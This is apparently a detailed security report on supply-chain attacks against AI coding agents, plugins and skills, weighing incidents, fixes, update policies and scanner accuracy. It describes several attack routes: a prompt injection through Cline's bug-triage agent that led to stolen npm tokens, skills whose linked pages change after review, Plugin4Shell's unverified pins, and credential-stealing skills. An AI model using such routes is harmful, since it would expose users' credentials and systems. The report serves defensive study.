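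Nx normally published its packages with provenance, a signed record of where npm's copy came from. The malicious versions had none, so the Nx team could tell that they hadn't come from its usual build system. But npm installs packages with or without provenance, so the missing record didn't block the malicious versions.

Cline, a coding agent, had a milder version of the same problem. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line program, which remained available for about eight hours. Cline's *Post-mortem* says that the program was identical to the previous release, but the package also installed OpenClaw. StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

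Cline's users got a second agent, OpenClaw, that they hadn't asked for. Cline says correctly that it delivered no malicious code, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but whoever held the token could have published something much worse.

Cline had over a month to prevent this. The weakness was in an AI agent that sorted incoming bug reports. Anyone on GitHub could write to the agent, and the agent could run commands, so a prompt injection could eventually expose the project's publishing credentials. A researcher reported the weakness on 1 January, but Cline didn't act until the researcher went public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes and started replacing the credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The management page it used to check its work showed no active tokens.

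On 19 May 2026, attackers published three malicious versions of durabletask, an official Microsoft Python package with about 417,000 downloads a month. The malicious versions were removed within hours, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks.

Less than three weeks later, durabletask was attacked again. According to Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, an attacker used a contributor's compromised account to add a malicious change to its GitHub repository, and GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in response. This attack targeted people who use coding agents. Opening the repository in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code could run a program that collected credentials.

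The case most similar to an official agent plugin delivering harmful code came in September 2026. MemTensor makes software that gives agents long-term memory, including a plugin for OpenClaw. ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports that attackers got publishing tokens through the company's release system and published three malicious versions of the plugin. The malware ran when the agent's gateway started or when the agent recalled a memory, and it stole cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials.

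Publishers can make takeovers harder. Nx now requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor. Nx and Cline have both stopped using long-lived npm tokens, so attackers can no longer steal one.

Users can partly protect themselves by waiting before they install new versions. Someone who only installed versions that were at least a day old would have avoided the malicious releases of Nx, Cline and durabletask. This rule would also delay urgent security fixes by a day, so it needs an exception for them. It works only because other people install new versions sooner and notice problems.

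### A false copy in a genuine marketplace

In October 2026, a fake copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in the extension marketplace of the code editor Cursor. The attacker had broken into the marketplace's storage rather than slipping the extension past a review.

Cursor gets these extensions from Open VSX, a public registry, and serves them from its own cache. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attacker used a stolen credential to put modified copies of the extension directly into that cache. The copies were never on Open VSX, and Anthropic hadn't published them. They were available for about 11 hours on 29 October, and at most 5,000 users received one.

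The modified extension tried to let the attacker log in to the user's computer. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, this failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. The extension still sent the attacker details such as the username and public IP address, and it installed scripts that kept running after the user removed the extension. Cursor listed one malicious version in the notice, which it published the same day, but two weeks later it listed two.

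The break-in began at Fireworks, which trained and ran models for Cursor. Fireworks had exposed an access key to a store of old coding-agent sessions. A few of those sessions still contained credentials, which the attacker used to get into some of Cursor's internal tools. Even if Anthropic had done everything right, its users would still have received malware under its name.

A publisher's signature would have been more useful here than in the takeovers above. The attacker could change Cursor's copy of the extension, but nothing suggests that they could sign as Anthropic. If the editor had required a valid signature from Anthropic, it should have rejected the modified copies. A signature from Cursor's marketplace would have been less reassuring, because the attacker was inside Cursor's systems.

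### Impostors and publishers who turn

Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, had an official MCP server on GitHub but hadn't published it on npm, so somebody else was able to take the name postmark-mcp there. The first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, secretly sent a copy of each email to an outside server.

Postmark describes the publisher as an impostor who built up trust before adding the backdoor. Koi, which discovered the backdoor, also calls this impersonation, but says the developer used a real name and had a record of legitimate projects, and wonders why such a person turned malicious. Koi asked the developer for an explanation and got no reply.

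What would have helped depends on which account is right. Rules that reserve company names, such as ClawHub's, could have stopped an impostor from using Postmark's. They wouldn't stop a developer who publishes a good tool under an honest name and later decides to abuse it. To catch that, someone would have to check each new version, as Koi did when its software flagged the change in 1.0.16.

Koi probably overestimated the damage by a lot. It estimated that the package had 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in use, and counted each of those as a separate organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. That gave 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. But Paubox puts the package's total downloads at 1,643, barely more than Koi's figure for one week. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but this didn't protect people who had already installed it.

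In August 2026, the security company Zenity reported a larger campaign in which attackers copied real skills and listed the copies on skills.sh under similar names. The copies were harmless at first. Once they had enough downloads, the attackers added instructions and code to steal credentials. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes malware that searched more than 100 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and similar secrets.

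One family of malicious skills had more than 1.7 million installs, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. That figure counts downloads rather than people, and Zenity couldn't say how many people the attackers had robbed. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills that Zenity reported, but users have to delete their own copies. Zenity also found hundreds of reserved names with no skill behind them yet, and it thinks attackers are keeping them for later.

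Because postmark-mcp and the copied skills started out clean, a registry that inspected only the first version would have approved them. A registry can deal with this by treating each update as a new package. It can also make established names harder to imitate, for instance by holding back new skills with names very close to those of popular ones.

Some campaigns spread malware through both fake repositories and hijacked real ones. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes "improved" versions of popular coding skills that have been spreading a Windows trojan since July 2026. On 26 November, the security company AIR found the malware in 487 public repositories. Most were copies of other repositories, but 20 belonged to real developers. The attacker had used a stolen GitHub token to add the malware to those 20, so people who avoided the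 copies and went to one of these developers could still have been infected.

A web address in a skill can become harmful even if nobody changes the skill. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the security company Manifold found that some placeholder addresses in skills now redirect visitors to scams. The skill authors may have meant no harm, but they had pointed their users to addresses they didn't control. They could have used example.com, which is permanently reserved for use as a placeholder.

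### A flaw in the proof of identity

Nx and Cline replaced their npm tokens with trusted publishing, which ties a package's releases to one GitHub repository. ClawHub offers plugin publishers a similar option.

In October 2026, the security company Bloom described a flaw in npm's version of Trusted Publishing. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, explains that npm identified repositories by name instead of by permanent ID. Because a name can pass to a new owner, the flaw could have let a stranger publish malicious code as a trusted project without stealing any credentials.

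Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after it received the report. Bloom says it stopped a customer's AI agent from installing one of the affected packages. That shows agents do try to install such packages, but a vulnerable package hasn't necessarily been attacked.

The flaw looks less serious than the number of packages suggests. The packages had a little over 10 million downloads in total, or fewer than 7,000 each on average, while Nx alone has about 6 million installs a week. Even with the flaw, trusted publishing is an improvement on long-lived tokens, which the attackers stole from both Nx and Cline.

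But a user couldn't have detected an attack that exploited this flaw by checking where the package came from, because npm itself would have shown the wrong origin. Only defences that don't depend on the origin would have helped, such as inspecting the files or limiting what they can do.

### What it would take to calculate a rate

These incidents show that trusted sources sometimes deliver harmful code, but not how often. The rate would be the number of harmful releases from trusted sources over some period, divided by the total number of their releases in that period. Nobody seems to have published that total.

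Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories. The number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000 during the first half of 2026, or about one skill in 300 by the end. Wang and colleagues confirmed 400 malicious skills among about 150,000, or one in 375. These rough figures don't separate official skills from the rest, so they don't show how much safer the official ones are.

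A good estimate would need to define "trusted source" and use a consistent unit. Hermes's list has four repositories, while a user who trusts any package with a verified publisher is trusting thousands. The attack on Nx could be counted as one incident, as 19 malicious releases, or by the number of computers affected.

The known cases give only a minimum number of attacks, because an attacker who quietly stole a few passwords might never appear in the statistics. Some of the known attacks were easy to notice. The Nx attackers posted stolen data in public, and the Amazon attacker contacted the news site 404 Media to embarrass the company, as BeyondMachines describes.

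Cline checked its releases on all four of its distribution channels from 21 December 2025, when the weakness appeared, to 17 February 2026. It compared npm packages file by file with the source code and matched its editor extensions to authorised runs of its build system. The only unauthorised release it found was 2.3.0. If the owners of official marketplaces did this regularly and published the totals, outsiders could work out how often unauthorised releases occur.

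None of the attacks described above came through the four repositories on Hermes's list, which is encouraging. But even a full year without an incident at any of the four would rule out only very high rates. If each repository averaged 0.75 incidents a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none at any of them in that time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one release in 10,000 is harmful, someone would have to check about 30,000 releases and find none harmful.

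### Why a rare takeover can outweigh many malicious packages

The number of people who could have received the code, the time it was available and the harm it did vary a lot between the main incidents:

| Incident | Time available | Possible reach | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer, July 2025 | At most eight days | Nearly 1 million installs | None, because the code failed |
| Nx, August 2025 | 4 to 5⅓ hours | 4 to 6 million installs a week | Over 1,000 working GitHub tokens leaked |
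| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Under two weeks | 1,643 downloads in total | Copied emails, number unknown |
| Cline, February 2026 | 8 hours | About 4,000 downloads | An unwanted agent installed |
| Copied skills on skills.sh, August 2026 | Unclear | 1.7 million installs for one family | Unknown |
| Claude Code extension on Cursor, October 2026 | 11 hours | At most 5,000 users | Computer details sent to the attacker |

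Nx was available for the shortest time but did the most measured damage, mainly because so many people install it. A rough calculation, using illustrative numbers for everything except Nx, shows how much this matters.

Suppose a registry has 300 malicious skills, and five people install each one before the registry removes it. That makes 1,500 victims. Now suppose attackers take over a package with 6 million installs a week, as Nx had, and hold it for four hours. If installs are spread evenly over the week, about 143,000 of them fall within those four hours. Many of these would be older versions or repeat installs by the same people, so assume that only 1% produce a victim. That still makes 1,430 victims, nearly as many as from all 300 malicious skills. (The 1% is a guess, but it fits the 1,400 or so repositories of stolen data in the real attack.)

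Any one install of the popular package is still much safer, though. The package has 6 million installs a week, or 312 million a year. If the takeover is the only one that year, about one install in 220,000 results in a victim. A skill picked at random from those ESET examined would be malicious about one time in 300.

The comparison is crude because Nx is in the example only because attackers hit it, so a typical popular package should do better, and because people don't choose skills at random. The skills.sh campaign also shows that malicious packages can have very high install counts. But the difference between one in 220,000 and one in 300 is so large that a trusted source probably does greatly lower each user's risk.

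People who trust the source and people who want to scan everything can therefore both be right about the numbers. Someone choosing between an official skill and an unknown one should usually pick the official one. A registry has to consider everyone who installs a package, so the most popular official packages are among the most important for it to check.

Small risks add up because agents install so many packages. Bloom found that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on some developers' machines, not counting dependencies. At 350 a month, a computer gets 4,200 packages a year. If each were as safe as the one in the example, with a one in 220,000 chance of causing harm, that computer would have about a 2% chance of an incident each year, and a company with 100 such computers could expect about two incidents a year.

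## Whether a check at install still holds when the code runs

Checks at installation cover a package at one moment. The source label identifies who published it, the scan examines the files as they are then, and the user consents to the permissions shown on the screen. The package may then run for months while other people keep changing things it depends on. Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

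Suppose a user installs a calendar plugin from a well-known publisher:

1. On 1 March, the registry scans version 1.0 and finds nothing wrong.
2. On 2 March, the user sees the publisher's name and the safe verdict, accepts the permissions and installs the plugin.
3. On 9 March, the publisher releases version 1.1, and the agent installs it overnight.
4. On 16 March, the author of a dependency releases a new version, which the plugin downloads the next time it starts.
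5. On 23 March, somebody rewrites a web page that the plugin tells the agent to consult.
6. On 24 March, the user asks the agent to book a meeting.

The agent now runs code and reads instructions that didn't exist when the user installed the plugin. All three changes may be improvements, but an attacker could have made any of them. Only the first changed the plugin's version number, so checking each new version would miss the other two.

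### A test skill that changed after review

In June 2026 the security company AIR showed how a linked web page can make an install check unreliable. It published a skill for designing landing pages that pointed agents to an outside page AIR controlled. After scanners had passed the skill, AIR changed that page but left the skill's own files the same.

*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, rated a fake agent skill safe. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram and says it reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. AIR designed the test to be harmless, and it collected only email addresses.

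The 26,000 figure is from AIR, which sells security products. AIR's later post, *Plugin4Shell*, goes further and says the test "seized control" of those agents. That overstates a test that collected an email address, though an agent that followed the page's instructions might also have followed more harmful ones.

Outside evidence supports some of the story. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the skill's submission and review on GitHub and found the file still available there on 23 September. This confirms that a public collection accepted the skill, but it doesn't show how many agents used it.

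Hoppe also points out that an honest author could have written nearly the same skill. New tools change quickly, so it makes sense to send an agent to the latest documentation. A scanner that treated every such link as an attack would raise many false alarms. Rescanning the skill wouldn't have helped much either. ClawHub rescans its skills every day, but a scan of unchanged files won't reveal a change to a page they link to.

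### Plugin4Shell

Many marketplaces pin each plugin to one reviewed version, as Hermes's plugin catalogue does. The pin is often a 40-character fingerprint of one snapshot of the plugin's code.

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, its name for a flaw in how four coding agents handled these pins. The agents selected the pinned version but didn't confirm that the files they received matched it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

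AIR found the flaw in May and told the four developers in June. The table lists their responses. Most come from Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which compared AIR's account with the developers' own pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Developer's response | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed a fix to AIR on 17 June | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| OpenAI Codex | OpenAI added a check on the files received, which AIR verified on 12 August | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
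| GitHub Copilot | GitHub said the flaw didn't affect Copilot | No fix found by 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | Google told AIR on 4 August that it was retiring the product | No fix planned; Google recommends its newer tool, Antigravity |

GitHub and AIR disagree about Copilot. Pixel Magazine's *Falha 0-click em agentes de código IA expõe plugins a ataque total* (2026) reports that a GitHub spokesperson said GitHub's website already blocks the method. AIR replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, such as Bitbucket. AIR seems to be right, because GitHub's own documentation says users can install plugins from any Git address. It also says that later changes to a repository's branches and tags don't affect a pinned plugin. The block protects people whose plugins are all on GitHub, but it doesn't make the agent check files from anywhere else.

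AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because an agent could install the altered code during an automatic update. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) says that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. However, Claude Code's default doesn't apply to community or third-party marketplaces. An attacker also had to control the repository of a plugin the victim already used, for instance by stealing a maintainer's account.

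These conditions make AIR's headline claim of "millions of agents affected" hard to interpret. Millions of people may use the four products, but AIR's post doesn't show how many had a plugin that an attacker could have replaced. Sakis found no report of a real attack. AIR also sells a plugin marketplace, which it says the flaw didn't affect.

Because of the flaw, a company could review a plugin, approve one version and pin it, and its staff could still receive something else. AIR notes that no marketplace could have fully fixed this, because the agent fetches the plugin.

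### Pinning with a check on the contents

To repair this, the agent checks which version it actually has after downloading the files and stops if that differs from the pinned version. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a one-line fix.

Pinning to a version number or tag gives weaker protection than pinning to a fingerprint, because the owner of a repository can often move a tag to different code. A fingerprint is computed from the contents of the files, so different files produce a different fingerprint.

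Many plugins are not pinned to a version. A Claude Code marketplace can pin its plugins, so Red Hat's warning that Claude Code plugins update without version pinning or a content check applies only to plugins the marketplace hasn't pinned.

A pin also covers only the plugin's own files. If the plugin downloads the newest version of another package when it starts, that package can change while the pin stays the same. To prevent this, the developer has to pin every dependency, including indirect ones. Semgrep's *Speedrunning SHA pinning for GitHub Actions org-wide*, which describes pinning the components of automated workflows across a company, calls this "kind of annoying". It recommends starting with a few projects, because pinning can break things.

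The agent can also record a package's fingerprint at installation and check the files against it later. A mismatch shows that the files have changed. As with a signature, a match doesn't show that they were safe to begin with.

### Checking each update

Scanning every update could catch packages that start out harmless and turn malicious later, as postmark-mcp did. But it also brings back old false alarms with each release, so a reviewer who has already accepted that a plugin starts a text editor would have to approve the same line again. To avoid this, the scanner could show reviewers only new findings. It should still scan the whole package, because a new line in a settings file can make an old script dangerous, for example by changing where the script uploads files.

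The agent can also ask for consent again when an update requires more access. This should cause less approval fatigue than asking about every update, but some harmful updates don't need more access. For example, the postmark-mcp server already had permission to send email, so an update could make it send copies of emails to a stranger without any new permission.

### Automatic updates and waiting periods

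Automatic updates can deliver compromised releases, but they also deliver security fixes, such as the one for Plugin4Shell. Claude Code and Codex normally update themselves, so Sakis expects most of their users had the fix long before AIR published. According to Digital Matters, Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.179 listed nine changes but didn't mention this fix. Anyone who relied on the notes to decide which updates to install could have stayed vulnerable.

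Fixes of this kind are common. Vaughan (2026), in *Your Codex CLI Version Is a Security Boundary*, cites an analysis in which Backslash Security found 12 security-relevant fixes to the agent itself in seven weeks of Codex releases. Plugins may need fewer fixes, but someone who pins a plugin and forgets about it will miss every later fix to it.

However, automatic updates can spread a compromised release before most people have heard of it. Nx's editor extension did this by always running the newest version.

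GitHub Copilot's terminal program automatically updates plugins from its built-in marketplace at the start of each session in a trusted folder. Users have to opt in to automatic updates for any marketplace they add, and a project's settings can't do it for them. This is sensible if the built-in marketplace is safer, but if an attacker got a harmful update into it, users would receive it at the start of their next session in a trusted folder.

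In *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, Trent (2026) recommends turning off automatic updates wherever an agent doesn't fully verify what it installs. With Plugin4Shell, that would have given users more time to hear about an attack, but the agent still wouldn't have checked the files when users updated by hand.

A waiting period is a compromise in which the agent still updates automatically, but only to versions that have been public for a set time. The right length depends on how quickly other people notice a bad release. One day would have been enough for Nx and Cline, but perhaps not for Amazon Q or postmark-mcp, whose harmful versions may have stayed up for a week or more.

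Waiting longer to update also delays fixes. The Codex figures include twelve fixes in 49 days, or about one every four days. If they arrived evenly, a team that waited a week before each update would have been missing 1.7 published fixes on average. A team that waited one day would have been missing about 0.24 on average, and would have had every published fix at least three-quarters of the time.

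For most users, a wait of about a day therefore looks better than either instant updates or a permanent pin. Publishers shouldn't be able to exempt urgent fixes from the wait on their own, because someone who has stolen a publisher's account could label a malicious release as urgent. The registry could confirm the fix first.

Waiting wouldn't have stopped AIR's test skill or an attack using Plugin4Shell. The test skill's files didn't change, and the Plugin4Shell flaw let different code arrive under a version the marketplace had already approved.

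### Instructions fetched at run time

A registry could address cases like the test skill by banning skills that tell the agent to follow instructions from outside pages. Authors would then have to put all the instructions in the package, where a scanner can read them and a fingerprint covers them. Trent notes that OWASP's list of risks for skills includes untrusted external instructions.

The ban would make some good skills worse. A copy of a tool's documentation goes out of date, and an agent that relies on it may install an old version or use a command that no longer works. The author would have to release an update each time the documentation changed, and each update would need another check.

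It would also be hard to enforce. Many skills need outside content, such as a web page to summarise or an email to answer, and any of it could contain a prompt injection. Even if a registry bans skills that tell the agent to obey a page, the agent may still follow instructions it finds there.

A narrower rule may work better. The agent could read outside pages freely but need approval before it installs software or runs commands that those pages suggest. A sandbox could enforce part of the rule by allowing installations only from approved addresses. The user would see more prompts, but fewer than if every outside page needed approval.

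Hoppe suggests that users write their own skills. This removes the unknown author, and a short skill may not take long to write. But if the skill links to a page that someone else controls, that page can still change.

### Updates in OpenClaw

OpenClaw's documented rules combine several of these remedies. When a user installs a community plugin from ClawHub without choosing a version, OpenClaw downloads the release and, for current packages, verifies its fingerprint before installing it. Some older releases have fingerprints only for individual files, so OpenClaw checks each file and refuses the package if any are missing, changed or extra.

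OpenClaw then records the plugin's source and fingerprints for later updates. Because the user didn't choose a version, the update command can move the plugin to newer releases. If the user had asked for version 1.2.3, the plugin would stay on it. If the user had asked for "beta", OpenClaw would keep following that label, but the label presumably moves to each new test release, so the code could still change.

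When OpenClaw installs a plugin from npm, it prepares the new version and its dependencies in a separate folder and replaces the installed version only after the integrity checks, the operator's install policy and any consent step have finished. If one of them rejects the update, the old version stays in place, so a false alarm doesn't leave the user without a working plugin. OpenClaw also prevents dependencies from running their own scripts during installation, but a harmful dependency could still act when the plugin runs.

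OpenClaw is stricter about plugins from remote marketplaces in Git repositories. It rejects any plugin whose files are outside the marketplace's own repository, so an attacker who takes over a plugin developer's separate repository can't change what the marketplace delivers. However, the marketplace's owner has to copy in every update, including urgent fixes.

Official plugins are exempt from capability consent during updates as well as at installation, so an official calendar plugin could gain new abilities without OpenClaw asking the user to accept them. An update can also remove the pin on a plugin that OpenClaw owns and return it to automatic tracking. This can happen if the pinned version is no newer than the main program, unless the user names a version in the update command. Removing the pin probably helps keep plugins compatible with OpenClaw, but someone who pinned an official plugin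 after reviewing its code could end up running a version they haven't reviewed.

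## How accurate skill scanners are

A scan can give the wrong verdict even when it covers exactly the files an agent is about to run. Researchers usually measure a scanner's accuracy by its detection rate, which is the share of harmful skills it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless skills it flags. A user who sees a warning also needs to know what share of the skills that get such a warning are harmful. That share depends on both rates and on how common harmful skills are at the source.

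In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran NVIDIA's SkillSpector on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files at Workloft, which runs its own group of agents. They did not use the scanner's optional language model. SkillSpector returned 276 high or critical findings, and Alfred and Bob read all of them.

None of the findings pointed to a malicious package. Seven were accurate. Three of these concerned settings that the team keeps broad on purpose, and four concerned older skills that told the agent to read a credentials file directly. The other 269 (97.5%) were false alarms. Some came from skills that quote a typical attack to warn the agent about it, and some from the team's security hooks, which contain the patterns they are supposed to block. These counts exclude another 5,174 findings, all from one rule that fired on software bundled with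 two plugins.

Alfred and Bob then planted ten harmful skills of their own. SkillSpector caught nine when they told it to block on any high or critical finding, but would have caught only six under its default rule, which blocks on the total score. The stricter setting would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless packages. That is a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 38%, and yet every warning of malice about the team's real packages was wrong, because there was nothing malicious to find. (Ten planted skills are also too few to measure detection well. A result of nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.)

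### Results on labelled test sets

Larger tests use collections of skills that researchers have already labelled. *MalSkillBench* has 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Its researchers made 3,214 of the malicious skills for the test and collected 703 that real attackers had published. They took the harmless ones from the most downloaded skills on ClawHub. These are the results for five of the 12 scanner set-ups they tried:

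| Scanner | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The scanners that caught most of the malicious skills also flagged many popular harmless ones, and the two that rarely raised false alarms missed most of the malicious skills.

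VirusTotal's measured false-alarm rate is probably too low, because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal. Its detection rate depends heavily on the sample. It detected 87.9% of the 703 skills from real attackers. Of those skills, about 87% deliver malware, which VirusTotal is built to recognise, and 81% came from two accounts. That detection rate is a better guide to the attacks seen so far, and the lower rate on the other sample is a better guide to how VirusTotal would do if attackers changed their methods. A harmful update from a hijacked official account might not resemble either sample.

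In *SKILLLITE*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner that uses a small language model running on the user's own hardware. Fixed rules collect suspicious passages. The model infers from SKILL.md what the skill should need, then judges whether the passages are consistent with those needs. On MalSkillBench, SKILLLITE detected 86.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 5.1% of the harmless ones.

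Ou and colleagues also tested SKILLLITE on 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, had found on public registries, along with 299 harmless skills. Its detection rate fell to 73.7%, with 4.8% false alarms. Some other scanners did far worse. SkillWard's detection rate fell from 60.7% on MalSkillBench to 7.1%, and the rate for SkillSpector's rules-only mode fell from 47.8% to 15.9%. AI-Infra-Guard detected 87.3% of the malicious skills, but it also flagged 16.7% of the harmless ones and took over 90 seconds per skill. Ou and colleagues ran the competing scanners with the same small model wherever they could, so some might do better with a stronger one.

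Even the same scanner can produce different results on the same test set. *MalSkillBench* reports that the rules-only mode of Cisco's scanner detected 35.6% of the malicious skills and flagged 9.6% of the harmless ones, while Ou and colleagues got 25.7% and 12.0%. That mode doesn't use a language model, so the difference probably comes from a different version or different settings. A ten-point gap between scanners in two separate papers may therefore mean very little.

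Gandhi and colleagues report the best combination of detection and false-alarm rates on MalSkillBench. Their scanner detected 91.0% of the malicious skills in a random sample of 1,000 and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Like Ou and colleagues, they tested their own system, and each team's system did best overall in its own comparison. That is normal in this kind of research, but it is a reason to wait for someone else to repeat the test.

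Harmful skills have passed scanners in practice as well as in tests. Unit 42 found five on ClawHub between February and May 2026 that the registry's checks had not blocked.

### How often scanners agree

If one scanner is unreliable, a registry could run several and see whether they agree. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a pattern-matching analyser on the latest public versions of 67,453 ClawHub skills as of 31 May 2026. A skill counted as flagged if a scanner labelled it suspicious or malicious.

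At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, more than half. In 81.9% of those cases, only one did. All three flagged just 468 skills. For any two scanners, the skills both flagged were at most 10.4% of the skills either flagged.

That last figure overstates the disagreement, because SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills and the pattern matcher only 6.6%. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that the pattern matcher did, their overlap would have been only 13.5%. It actually flagged 79% of them. VirusTotal and the pattern matcher are a better example of disagreement, since they flagged similar numbers of skills (5,225 and 4,434) but had only 586 in common.

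Some disagreement is healthy, since the scanners examine different things. If only one scanner flags a skill, the skill might have a problem that the other methods can't detect, or the flag might equally be a false alarm. The number of scanners that flag a skill isn't enough to tell which.

Agreement among all three scanners is also a poor predictor of ClawHub's final verdict, which comes from a language model that sees the scanners' results and other information about the skill. The verdict was "malicious" for 206 skills. SkillSpector had no result for 192 of them, so at most 14 could be among the 468 skills that all three scanners flagged. A rule that blocked only those 468 skills would have let through at least 192 of the 206 that ClawHub judged malicious, and would have blocked at least 454 that ClawHub didn't judge malicious.

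The missing results also affect one of the paper's main findings. Koc and colleagues report that SkillSpector flagged only 6.8% of the malicious skills while VirusTotal flagged 72.8%, and conclude that the two detect different kinds of risk. That may well be true, but SkillSpector had results for only 14 of the malicious skills, and it flagged all of them. The final verdict is also not an independent check on VirusTotal, because VirusTotal's results help determine it. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are automated and that people still need to review the disputed cases.

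ClawHub rated 37.8% of skills "suspicious", which means that somebody should review them before trusting them. A known OpenClaw maintainer published one of these skills, which controls a Roku television device. The skill is genuine and nobody suspects the author, but the warning has some basis because the description doesn't properly disclose some of the ways the skill can send commands. ClawHub gave a clean verdict to another skill, which copies the user's meeting notes to local files, although SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100. That skill uses the user's existing login, and its documentation explains this.

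*Context Matters* found just as little agreement on skills.sh. Five scanners had examined the same 27,111 skills there. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33.

In the same study, scanners flagged skills from popular projects about as often as skills overall. At least one scanner flagged 21.4% of the skills in repositories with more than 1,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) and 16.2% of those with more than 1,000 installs, compared with 19.3% of all skills. Popular skills aren't necessarily official, but this suggests that a good reputation does little to prevent warnings.

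### Adding the surrounding project

The marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspect, 23.0% on skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. *Context Matters* collected 238,180 different skills from these marketplaces and GitHub, and examined how many of the warnings would still seem justified after checking the project each skill came from. A command that seems alarming when the skill is read alone may make sense to someone who can also see the program it is meant to control.

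The researchers randomly sampled 3,000 pairs of a skill and its repository from skills that two scanners had both flagged as serious, and were able to analyse 2,887 of them. A language model compared each skill with the project's README and up to three other files, looking for signs that the project itself was malicious. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The analysis cost about $24.

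This is strong evidence that most of the warnings were false alarms, but the 0.52% is not an estimate of how many skills are malicious. The figure leaves out ClawHub, the marketplace with the most warnings, because skills there have no GitHub project to compare with. The researchers also checked their method by hand on only 18 repositories, all harmless, so the study doesn't show how many malicious skills the method would wrongly clear.

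Looking at the surrounding project would also be least effective after a takeover. If an attacker adds a few harmful lines to a skill in a respected project, the README, the code and the project's history all still look right. This check is partly a way of trusting the source, and it misses the same attacks.

### Why published rates of malicious skills differ

Published figures for harmful skills range from almost half to fewer than one in 600. The table includes some from earlier in this report.

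| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Context Matters* | About 17,000 on ClawHub | Flagged in the marketplace's scanner reports | 46.8% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub | "Suspicious" or "malicious" verdict | 38.1% |
| Snyk | 3,984 on two registries | At least one critical issue | 13.4% |
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub | Judged malicious in an audit | 11.9% |
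| Snyk | The same 3,984 | Confirmed as malicious by staff | 1.9% |
| Koc and colleagues | The same 67,453 | "Malicious" verdict | 0.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | About 150,000 on seven registries | Flagged, then confirmed as malicious | 0.27% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on two registries | Harmful behaviour observed and confirmed | 0.16% |

Most of the range comes from what each study counted. Liu and colleagues had the strictest test. They called a skill malicious only if it did something harmful, such as stealing credentials or secretly sending data out, and the evidence pointed to deliberate abuse instead of a mistake. They applied this in stages:

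1. Pattern matching and a language model picked out 4,287 suspicious skills from the 98,380.
2. The researchers ran each of these in a sandbox with fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers reviewed the 762 separately and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The registries have since removed all 157. An earlier study, which *Context Matters* summarises, examined 31,132 skills from the same two registries and reported a security vulnerability in 26.1% of them. That is about 160 times the rate Liu and colleagues found, mostly because the earlier study counted weaknesses while Liu and colleagues counted attacks.

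Counts of weaknesses and counts of malicious skills can both be accurate. Analysts confirmed 53 of the 59 weaknesses (90%) that Gandhi and colleagues' scanner reported on GitHub. None of the affected skills was malicious, so it would have been wrong to treat the same findings as evidence of malice.

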